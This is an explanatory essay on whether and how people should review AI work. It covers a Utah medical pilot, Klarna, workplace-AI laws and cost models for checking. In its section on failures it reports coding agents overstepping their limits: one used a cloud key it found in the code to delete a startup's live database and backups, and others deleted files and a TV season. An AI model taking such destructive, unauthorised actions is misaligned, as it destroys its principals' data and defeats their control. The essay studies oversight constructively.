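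Seven months after the January 2026 launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. All the results published by then came from human-in-the-loop AI, although the pilot had become widely known as autonomous medicine.

Those results cover the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would have neither physician's support.

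The 97% is generous because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 91%, they might have objected to some of those cases.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought the rest were overly cautious, which works out to about 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but the published agreement rate would then be out of date, because the system would be approving kinds of cases it had previously sent to a doctor.

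Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether patients did better or worse than those who renewed through an ordinary clinic.

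About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic itself judged the risk to be minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

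The absence of serious incidents is reassuring but doesn't rule out rare ones. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If another 1,000 patients passed without a dangerous renewal, that limit would fall to about 0.24%, provided the reviewers would have noticed one.

Doctronic also chose the drugs, starting with about 190 common medicines and excluding controlled substances and injectable drugs. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board.

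By October, Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The programme expanded before it had published any results from renewals that took effect without a physician. Doctronic's 12-month agreement ends in January 2027, and the company must give the state a final report within 30 days of that date. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires the report to include any harm to users, complaints and legal action.

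### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let its AI answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had taken over two-thirds of its customer service chats, handling 2.3 million in the first month. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that by December the company had stopped hiring and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had been arguing that AI could eventually replace all jobs.

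In May 2025 Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which the new staff log in from home when they want to work, in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup".

Klarna changed less than many people thought when they took this as proof that autonomous customer service had failed. The AI was still handling two-thirds of enquiries, according to Customer Experience Dive. Siemiatkowski hoped that the new recruits would replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside contractors, so some recruits would take over work that people were already doing. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* adds that the company still expected its workforce to shrink as people left. By early 2026, Klarna said the AI did the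 work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

Klarna's reversal gave customers a way to leave the AI and talk to a person, but Klarna didn't hire people to check the AI's answers. A customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person. The reversal is therefore little evidence for or against human review.

To handle 2.3 million chats in a month, 700 agents working 160 hours each would have to finish about 20 an hour, or one every three minutes. Unless they handled several at once, most of the chats must have been short, simple enquiries.

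All the performance figures come from Klarna itself, which reported that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat issues is the more useful result, because customers often come back when an answer doesn't solve their problem, though some may have given up instead. None of these reports gives the share of the AI's answers that were correct, or compares similar enquiries handled by the AI and by people. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether Klarna brought people back because the AI made too many mistakes or because customers disliked having no alternative.

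### Failures with and without a human check

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' website, the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key to the company's cloud account in the code and used it to delete the database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to both this post and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

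Someone watching the agent would have had almost no chance of stopping it. The same is true of an incident involving Anthropic's coding agent, described in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, a supervisor who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,600 files.

A person who had to approve each action at PocketOS would have had a chance, perhaps a small one, of preventing the loss. The approval prompt would have had to show that the key opened the live database. Even when the danger was plain, the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of the commands. The company could have prevented the loss more dependably by keeping the key out of the agent's reach and storing a backup where that key didn't work, since neither measure depends on someone paying attention.

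In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the entire final cut of a Swedish reality competition show weeks before its planned release (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A reviewer would have had a better chance of preventing the deletion here, because an editor would need no technical knowledge to refuse a request to delete the finished season, as long as the request named the files in words the editor would recognise.

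Other failures happened despite human checks. In 31 of the 290 file incidents described earlier, the prompt left out information the user needed, so a better prompt might have saved some of the files. In the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the investigators had far longer than nine seconds and could have looked for other evidence before acting on the facial recognition match.

The interval cancers in MASAI are harder to judge. At least one radiologist read every scan in the AI-supported group, and about 80 women still developed a cancer that screening had not detected. Some of those tumours would have been invisible at the time, so no reviewer could have found them. A second reader might have caught some of the others. But the group in which two radiologists read every scan had slightly more interval cancers, so returning to that arrangement would probably not have reduced the total.

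### Why these cases can't settle the comparison

Companies give AI the work that it is most likely to do well. Doctronic left out injections, and Klarna's assistant answers mainly simple questions. This is sensible, but it makes any comparison with the remaining human work misleading. Suppose the refund desk gives its agent 700 simple requests and its clerks 300 difficult ones:

| | Agent's accuracy | Clerks' accuracy |
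|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 98% | 99% |
| Difficult requests | 75% | 90% |

The clerks are better than the agent at both kinds of request, but the shop would observe 98% accuracy for the agent and 90% for the clerks, and might conclude that it should automate the remaining requests.

Letting people choose between AI and a human can also distort a comparison. In the job-interview trial, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI, and they scored lower on the language test than those who picked a recruiter (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6). If the company had offered everyone a choice and compared the results, the AI's interviews would have seemed to produce weaker candidates. Jabarian and Henkel avoided this by randomly assigning applicants in the other two groups to the AI or a recruiter.

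Company reports may also give a skewed picture, because companies have little reason to announce a disappointing pilot and can choose which numbers to release from a successful one. Klarna reported the number of chats and how long they took, which are easy to count and favourable to the AI.

News reports have the opposite bias, because a deleted database is dramatic and its owner notices at once. An agent that overpays 1,000 customers by $5 each may never make the news, and the shop may never find out. Lists of incidents don't solve this. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells AI security, so its selection may be biased. But even a neutral list wouldn't give a failure rate because, like the 290 file reports, it would cover only cases that went wrong. A fair comparison would need failure rates for unsupervised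 agents, agents under human review and people working without AI.

A good trial can take so long that the AI has changed by the time the results are published. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026, when researchers were already testing a newer version of the AI. The delay was unavoidable because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. In most office work, errors show up much sooner.

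Employers also rarely run both arrangements side by side. Some of the pooled laboratory experiments tested AI alone, but neither MASAI nor the job-interview trial did. To compare full review with none, the refund desk could randomly send half its requests to a clerk and let the agent settle the other half. An auditor would then rework them all without knowing which were which. If review cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, the desk would need about 2,300 requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It receives 4,600 requests in less than five weeks, but at six minutes each the audit would take 460 hours, more than eleven weeks of one clerk's time. That much work is a serious obstacle for a small shop, but 4,600 cases is only 0.2% of the chats Klarna's AI handled in its first month.

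## Accountability and the legal meaning of a human decision

The manager at the refund desk wanted human review because a particular person has to answer for a refund that goes wrong, which has little to do with error rates. A company may keep a person in a workflow to reduce errors, or to have someone who can explain a decision, reconsider it when the affected person objects, and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The second aim is accountability, and many laws on AI at work are meant to secure it.

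### Why better AI doesn't remove the need

Suppose a large retailer handles 1,000 disciplinary cases a year. Its managers wrongly punish 30 employees, and an AI working alone would wrongly punish 10. On error rates alone, the retailer should leave the decisions to the AI, but those ten employees would still need to find out what the decision was based on and put their side to someone who can reverse it. A more accurate AI would reduce the number of people who need an accountable person, but some would need one at any error rate above zero.

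This doesn't mean a manager must approve every case beforehand. As at the refund desk, reviewing every decision by an AI this accurate could add more errors than it removed. The retailer could let the AI's decisions take effect and allow every punished employee to appeal to a manager. If eight of the ten wrongly punished employees appealed and six won, four would remain wrongly punished, though the manager might also let off a few people who deserved their punishment.

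An appeal works badly when the harm is immediate. An employee dismissed on Friday may have missed a rent payment by the time the appeal succeeds. In such cases, accountability is a reason to review decisions before they take effect, even if the review makes them somewhat less accurate.

A company can pay compensation without having a person review its decisions. Whether a second AI could hear appeals depends on what the appeals are for. If they exist only to correct errors, the best judge is whoever makes the fewest, and that may be an AI. If employees are also owed a hearing from someone who must personally justify the decision, an AI can't provide it, however accurate it is. Accuracy figures can't settle whether employees are owed such a hearing. Most Americans in the YouGov poll said they definitely would not let AI alone decide whether they got a job, but the poll doesn't show whether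 they feared mistakes or wanted a person to answer to them.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

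In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

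Elish's idea is a serious objection to keeping a reviewer for the sake of accountability. A clerk who gets 3,000 approval prompts a week will eventually approve a bad payment. If the shop can then blame and dismiss the clerk and carry on, it has less reason to fix the agent. The people who chose the agent and set the clerk's workload escape scrutiny. Green made the same complaint about the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

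One reply is to give reviewers real control, including enough time, information and authority to disagree. This would help, but control depends partly on how the job is designed. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that they had the power to stop, and it would be odd to blame each of them individually for such a common failure.

A better reply is to hold the company liable no matter who clicked "approve". The company then pays when review fails, so it has a reason to check whether its reviewers catch errors. It could still pay the penalty and dismiss the reviewer, so reviewers also need protection.

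However, reviewers sometimes do have the power to act. The driver in Tempe, for example, could have watched the road. Excusing every reviewer would remove a reason to be careful. Reviewers should be blamed according to what they could realistically have noticed and done.

### What SB 947 requires

California's governor signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as the first such law in the country. The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers "automated decision systems", which produce scores, classifications or recommendations that assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The definition includes ordinary statistical models as well as AI.

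An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relied on the system when it disciplined or dismissed an employee:

- If it relied *solely* on the system, it broke the law.
- If it relied *primarily* on the system, a human must corroborate the decision and the employee must receive a written notice.
- If it relied on the system to a lesser extent, it needs neither corroboration nor a notice.

The statute doesn't define "solely", "primarily" or "corroborate". It lists personnel files, colleagues' reviews and witness interviews among the information a reviewer may use. But it doesn't require any of them, because it also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". A manager may therefore check a score against the same records the software used to calculate it.

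Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The version that the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analysed in June (*SB 947*, 2026) still required an independent investigation. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later replaced this requirement with the present wording. They also removed independent contractors from the bill and cut a clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

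SB 947 is stronger in one respect than the similar bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. The law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that the older bill required a reviewer to examine other information but never required the reviewer to overturn the result. Under SB 947, an employer may not use a result that it cannot corroborate, or that the reviewer has found to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

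The notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. These requirements go some way towards an explanation, but the contact only has to provide information, and the statute doesn't let the employee appeal to anyone who can reverse the decision.

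The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the employer pays a penalty of $500 per violation. If proper corroboration takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $120. A company that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping corroboration unless it expected to be caught at least 24% of the time. The deterrent is somewhat larger than this suggests, because one dismissal may involve several violations and a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

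### A manager who agrees with every score

Suppose the retailer's software scores its clerks using their refund logs and, over a year, recommends dismissing 50 of them. The manager dismisses all 50. Whether this is legal depends on what the manager did before agreeing.

| What the manager does | Likely position under SB 947 | Errors it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "dismiss" without opening the file | Sole reliance, so unlawful | None |
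| Checks the score against the refund log | Probably lawful | The software misread the log |
| Also reads the clerk's cases and hears the clerk's side | Lawful | The log itself is wrong or misleading |

If two clerks shared a login, the log might record one clerk's mistakes under the other's name. A manager who checked the score against the log would find that they matched and dismiss the wrong person. The title of a guide from the employment law firm CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), describes the ban on sole reliance well, but the person who makes the decision may have no information beyond what the software used.

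All three managers agreed 50 times out of 50, so the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish them. It is useful only if someone knows how accurate the scores are. If 95% of the recommendations are right, independently of one another, there is only an 8% chance that all 50 are, so a careful manager would very probably have found something to reject. If 99% are right, the chance is about 60%, and agreeing every time is not unusual.

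The manager's habits matter in a dispute because part of the burden of proof is on the employer. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. If the manager kept no notes, the employer has little evidence for either. The employer will also find it hard to argue that a score was only one of several factors if the manager followed it every time.

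The weak point is that someone must first show that the employer used a system. An employer that believes it did not rely primarily on the system sends no notice, so the dismissed clerk may never learn that the score existed. The burden-of-proof clause also refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, although the duties concern disciplinary or termination decisions. The word "deactivation", which usually means locking a worker out of an app, appears to be left over from an earlier draft. An employer might argue that the clause doesn't cover non-disciplinary dismissals, such as layoffs based on scores.

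### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Both have duties when the system is "high-risk". *Recital 57* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the workplace uses that should count as high-risk, including hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring people, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or traits.

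The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires a provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so human-on-the-loop oversight can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

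Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak remedy, given Green's evidence that training and warnings don't remove the bias. It is also difficult to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the provider supplied a warning but not whether an overseer kept it in mind while working. The share of errors that overseers catch would be better evidence. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require that figure, though a regulator could argue that a provider needs it to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

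The European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers, requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements correspond fairly well to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, except that Article 26 does not require overseers to want to do the job properly.

Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk covered by the Act, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Because this duty covers systems that only assist, an employer can't avoid giving notice by playing down the role of the score, as it can under SB 947.

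An employer also can't escape these duties just by adding a reviewer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as described in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification. It matters only as evidence that the AI's task is minor, for example because it is purely preparatory.

None of this applies to employers yet. The duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review confirms that the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for AI used in employment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

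A supplier that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Suppliers update AI products often, so many may not keep this exemption for long, but the exemption also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

The same regulation relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until the high-risk rules start, the AI Act therefore doesn't require an employer to show that the person reviewing an AI's dismissal recommendations is competent to do so.

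The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to a meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the right itself, so it is unclear whether a dismissed worker could use the right before December 2027.

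### Rights that apply sooner

European workers already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. This is closer to the retailer's appeal than to review of every case, because the human can intervene after the AI has decided.

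The protection depends on the word "solely", which under the EU guidelines mentioned earlier also covers decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By similar reasoning, if a manager follows every dismissal score, a court might treat the score as the decision even though the manager signs each dismissal.

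AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, explains that the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. A worker whose manager had some real influence on the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and still be able to request an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has clearer rules for people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. These rights also cover self-employed workers, whereas California's legislators removed independent contractors from SB 947.

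The directive also partly addresses the moral crumple zone. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This would protect the clerk who expects trouble for overruling an agent that turns out to have been right, but it would not stop the platform from blaming an overseer who missed an error.

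EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so a courier can enforce these rules against a platform only to the extent that national law contains them. This is true even in a country that missed the deadline.

### Work the laws leave alone

All four laws protect people who are subject to decisions, but none requires a person to check every piece of work an AI produces.

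| Law | Decisions covered | Main human role | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees in California | Corroborate, if the employer relied primarily on the system | July 1, 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene when the person asks, where the contract or consent exception applies | May 2018 |
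| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, including hiring, dismissal and monitoring at work | Oversee the system, with power to override it | December 2, 2027 for employment |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of people who work through platforms | Decide on suspensions and terminations, and review contested decisions | National laws due December 2, 2026 |

These laws would therefore not normally require a person to review the refund agent's decisions, even if it paid 1,000 customers a week. Refusing an $80 refund is unlikely to affect a customer as seriously as Article 22 requires, and refunds are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Nor would these laws normally require human review of an AI that drafts emails or summarises meetings. Other laws still apply, such as consumer law if the shop withholds money it owes, but they regulate the outcome, whether or not a clerk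 approved it.

The legal position changes if the shop uses the agent's records to judge its staff. Software that compares clerks' speed and recommends whom to dismiss would be high-risk in the EU and fall under SB 947 in California. The job interviews in the Philippine trial would also be a high-risk use if an employer held them in the EU, but SB 947 wouldn't cover them because it doesn't apply to hiring.

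### Whether a supervisor makes AI monitoring more acceptable

Workers may not feel that keeping a person involved makes up for the use of AI. In *Let Me Check on You*, a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA, Nikolova (2026) tested this with a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults. Participants read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker and rated how satisfied that worker would be with the job. They then learned that the factory was introducing a system to monitor for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and rated the worker's satisfaction again.

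Nikolova randomly varied who or what did the watching: human supervisors, AI, or AI together with human supervisors. The system's purpose and functions were the same in all three versions. This table compares the two versions with AI against human supervisors alone, in standard deviations:

| Rating of the job | AI only | AI and human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
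| Social value | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The ratings were almost the same with and without the supervisors, whom Nikolova had expected to soften the effect of the AI. Respondents considered the AI systems as effective as human supervisors but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. Doubts about accuracy therefore don't seem to explain the lower ratings.

The effects are small. A drop of 0.15 standard deviations would move an average rating from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that supervisors helped a little with job satisfaction, but they do show that adding supervisors didn't bring the ratings back to the level seen with human supervision alone.

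Respondents were imagining someone else's job, and their average age was about 55, so workers who work under such a system might react differently. The system in the story only gave safety advice, such as telling a worker to take a break. Nobody faced discipline or dismissal, so the experiment can't show how much workers would value a supervisor with the power to reverse a decision against them.

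## From users' definition of reliability to rules for oversight

The laws on AI at work leave the refund desk free to decide how many refunds a person should check. Someone at the shop might try to settle the matter by citing the survey of AI users:

1. Most people who use AI at work define reliable AI as AI plus human review.
2. Their definition is good evidence of what makes work dependable.
3. Review, as companies practise it, delivers that dependability.
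4. The benefit is worth the cost.

Therefore, organisations should require human review of AI's work.

Connext Global does not go this far. In its report, it recommends "clear guardrails for what gets reviewed, who owns exceptions and when work escalates", which would allow some work to go unreviewed. But readers could easily draw the stronger conclusion from the report's headline.

### How well the argument holds up

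Most users include review in their definition of reliability, even allowing for the answers that Connext Global didn't publish. Rutgers found a similar leaning among the wider public, who were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. But it is unclear what the users agreed on, because half of the 70% chose "light" review and Connext Global never specified how light. A shop could cite the survey to support checking one refund in twenty or checking all of them.

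Users' views are worth taking seriously as evidence because users see failures that a benchmark would miss. For example, 42% of them reported missing context, which a person who knows the customer can often supply. But users cannot know that review makes work dependable unless they know how many errors it catches. A worker who reads every letter before it goes out and never hears a complaint cannot tell whether the letters were right or the mistakes went unnoticed. The programmers who missed hidden defects in an agent's code, for example, still felt highly confident.

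Users' definition of reliability also can't serve as evidence that review makes AI more accurate. If "reliable" means "reviewed", then reviewed AI is reliable by definition, however often it is wrong. A clerk who approved all 1,000 refunds without reading them would make the desk reliable in this sense, but would let through all 100 of the agent's errors.

Review can work in practice. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, although the trial didn't isolate what the radiologists contributed. In everyday work, many workers say they rarely check AI output. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, a report on the Resume Now survey, also says that 15% of workers have used AI tools without telling their manager, and a company can't apply its review rule to work it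 doesn't know AI has done.

Even people who do review may catch too few errors. Suppose the refund clerk corrected only 13.6% of the agent's errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, and still wrongly changed 2% of the correct refunds. With the agent that gets 10% wrong, reviewing every refund would raise the week's errors from 100 to about 104. Clerks may well judge refunds better than the testers judged commands, but a shop can't know whether their review helps if it has never measured their accuracy.

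An hour of a clerk's time costs much less than a serious mistake. With the 10% agent, full review takes about an hour for each error it removes, so if the clerk costs $30 an hour, review pays for itself once the average error costs more than about $30. With an agent that gets 4% wrong, removing an error costs almost $240. The shop could also spend those hours on something else, such as rewriting an unclear refund rule that causes half of the errors. Connext Global itself expects the best results where review is straightforward and the acceptable margin of error is clear, which is a reason to choose carefully where to use review.

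So the argument doesn't justify requiring human review everywhere. Users are right that the process around an AI matters as well as the AI, but a company can't use their definition to determine which process works. A more defensible rule would require each company to provide evidence that its process keeps errors acceptably low, whether it reviews every case or none.

### What each meaning of "reliable" would require

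The clerk, the bookkeeper and the manager all ticked "AI plus light review", but they need different rules.

For the clerk, "reliable" means accurate, so the shop should review less of the agent's work as its measured accuracy rises. The shop should set in advance the error rate at which full review ends and the rate at which it resumes. Otherwise, review may continue out of habit after the agent has improved, or lapse during a busy month when the agent is still making many mistakes.

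By "reliable," the bookkeeper means that the work has been checked, so the rule has to specify how good the check must be, not just that a person approves every refund. The shop could require its reviewers to correct at least 60% of planted errors and wrongly change no more than 2% of correct refunds. This definition does not require a human checker. A second AI that met both targets would also be acceptable, provided the shop had tested it on the agent's own mistakes, since models can fail on the same cases.

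The manager wants somebody to answer for the result, and a named owner matters more for that than inspection of every case. PwC Singapore, part of an accounting and consulting network, gives accountability and review to different people. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the firm runs a system of three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system suits its purpose and remains accountable for its responsible use, including whether there is proper oversight, while other people read and correct the drafts. The owner needs enough authority to change or stop the system and enough information to know when to do so.

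All three could accept an arrangement in which an agent settles small refunds on its own, someone audits its work weekly and a manager answers for the results. A clerk who approves 1,000 refunds without reading them should satisfy none of the three, although that arrangement formally fits the survey's definition better than the first.

### Choosing how much to review

A shop can estimate whether reviewing a group of cases is worth the money. In addition to the earlier rates *e* (the agent's errors), *d* (errors corrected) and *f* (correct results spoiled), let *L* be the cost of an error that gets through, *K* the cost of spoiling a correct result and *c* the cost of one check. Review pays for itself if the losses it prevents exceed what it costs:

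edL > c + (1 − e)fK

Suppose a two-minute check costs $1 and wrongly changing a correct refund costs $10 in delay and apologies. With a clerk who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct refunds, review is worthwhile only when an error costs more than the amount in this table:

| Agent's error rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | $20 |
| 2% | $100 |
| 1% | $200 |
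| 0.1% | $2,000 |

*L* depends on both the stakes and reversibility. The shop can easily pay a customer it wrongly refused, but it will rarely recover an overpayment. Work that is easy to check has a low *c* and usually a high *d*, though high volume can lower *d* because reviewers get tired. If the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the shop can pick out cases with a much higher *e* than average. Good calibration also helps it estimate how many errors remain in the other cases.

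These considerations point to different arrangements for different work:

| Arrangement | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Full review before effect | Few cases, costly or irreversible errors, and checks that demonstrably catch them |
| Selective review | Many cases, with the costly or doubtful ones easy to pick out |
| Random audit afterwards | Low measured error rate and mistakes the company can afford or put right |
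| AI checker | Clear written rules, or more actions than people can read attentively |
| No review | Mistakes that cost less than looking for them and soon come to light |

A company can combine them. An AI checker might test every refund against the price paid while a clerk audits a random sample.

Average costs are a poor guide to an error that could close the business. A clerk who stops 60% of such errors still lets 40% through, so the company should make it impossible for the agent to take the action that causes them. IMDA similarly prefers fixed technical limits to instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to delete a database might still do so if it has access.

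The framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses its own agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, which the agent handles alone, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it first. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

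Asking whether review is feasible is a useful addition, because companies otherwise tend to assign human review to anything dangerous, even if no reviewer could spot the danger. But Dayos defines reversibility too broadly. It places access requests in the lowest tier and describes every action there as reversible. If an impostor gains access, Dayos can withdraw it but can't undo the disclosure of files the impostor has already read. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposed solution, but this helps little because the user could be the impostor. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any tier, so outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works.

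### What companies, governments and unions recommend

In February 2026, Anthropic advised policymakers not to require people to approve every action an agent takes. It wanted rules to focus on "whether humans are in a position to effectively monitor and intervene". It asked developers to monitor agents after release, train them to recognise their own uncertainty, and give users a clear view of the work and simple ways to redirect it.

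Some of Anthropic's evidence came from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can step in less often while results improve, but not that stepping in less caused the improvement, because the models improved over the same months. Anthropic also used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

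Anthropic qualifies its advice by noting that outside software, in fields such as law, medicine or finance, verifying an agent's work may take significant effort. Where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work, it expects the move away from approving actions to be slower or to happen differently. The advice also assumes there is time to intervene, but at PocketOS there were only nine seconds.

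An option between approving everything and merely watching is for the agent to ask permission only for irreversible actions. These made up 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, so at that rate the agent would interrupt its user about once in 125 actions. This rule would reduce interruptions much less at the refund desk, where most cases end with a payment and a letter.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft that Microsoft opened to public consultation in September, sets out how the company's in-house models should behave. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models. The draft is 37 pages long and should guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*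 (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

These principles would support Anthropic's approach, since a supervisor can't intervene effectively if the agent resists or gets around the restriction. But they don't specify which refunds a clerk should see. Even a perfectly obedient agent can misread an order, and a clerk who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to intervene. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there were no results to judge it by.

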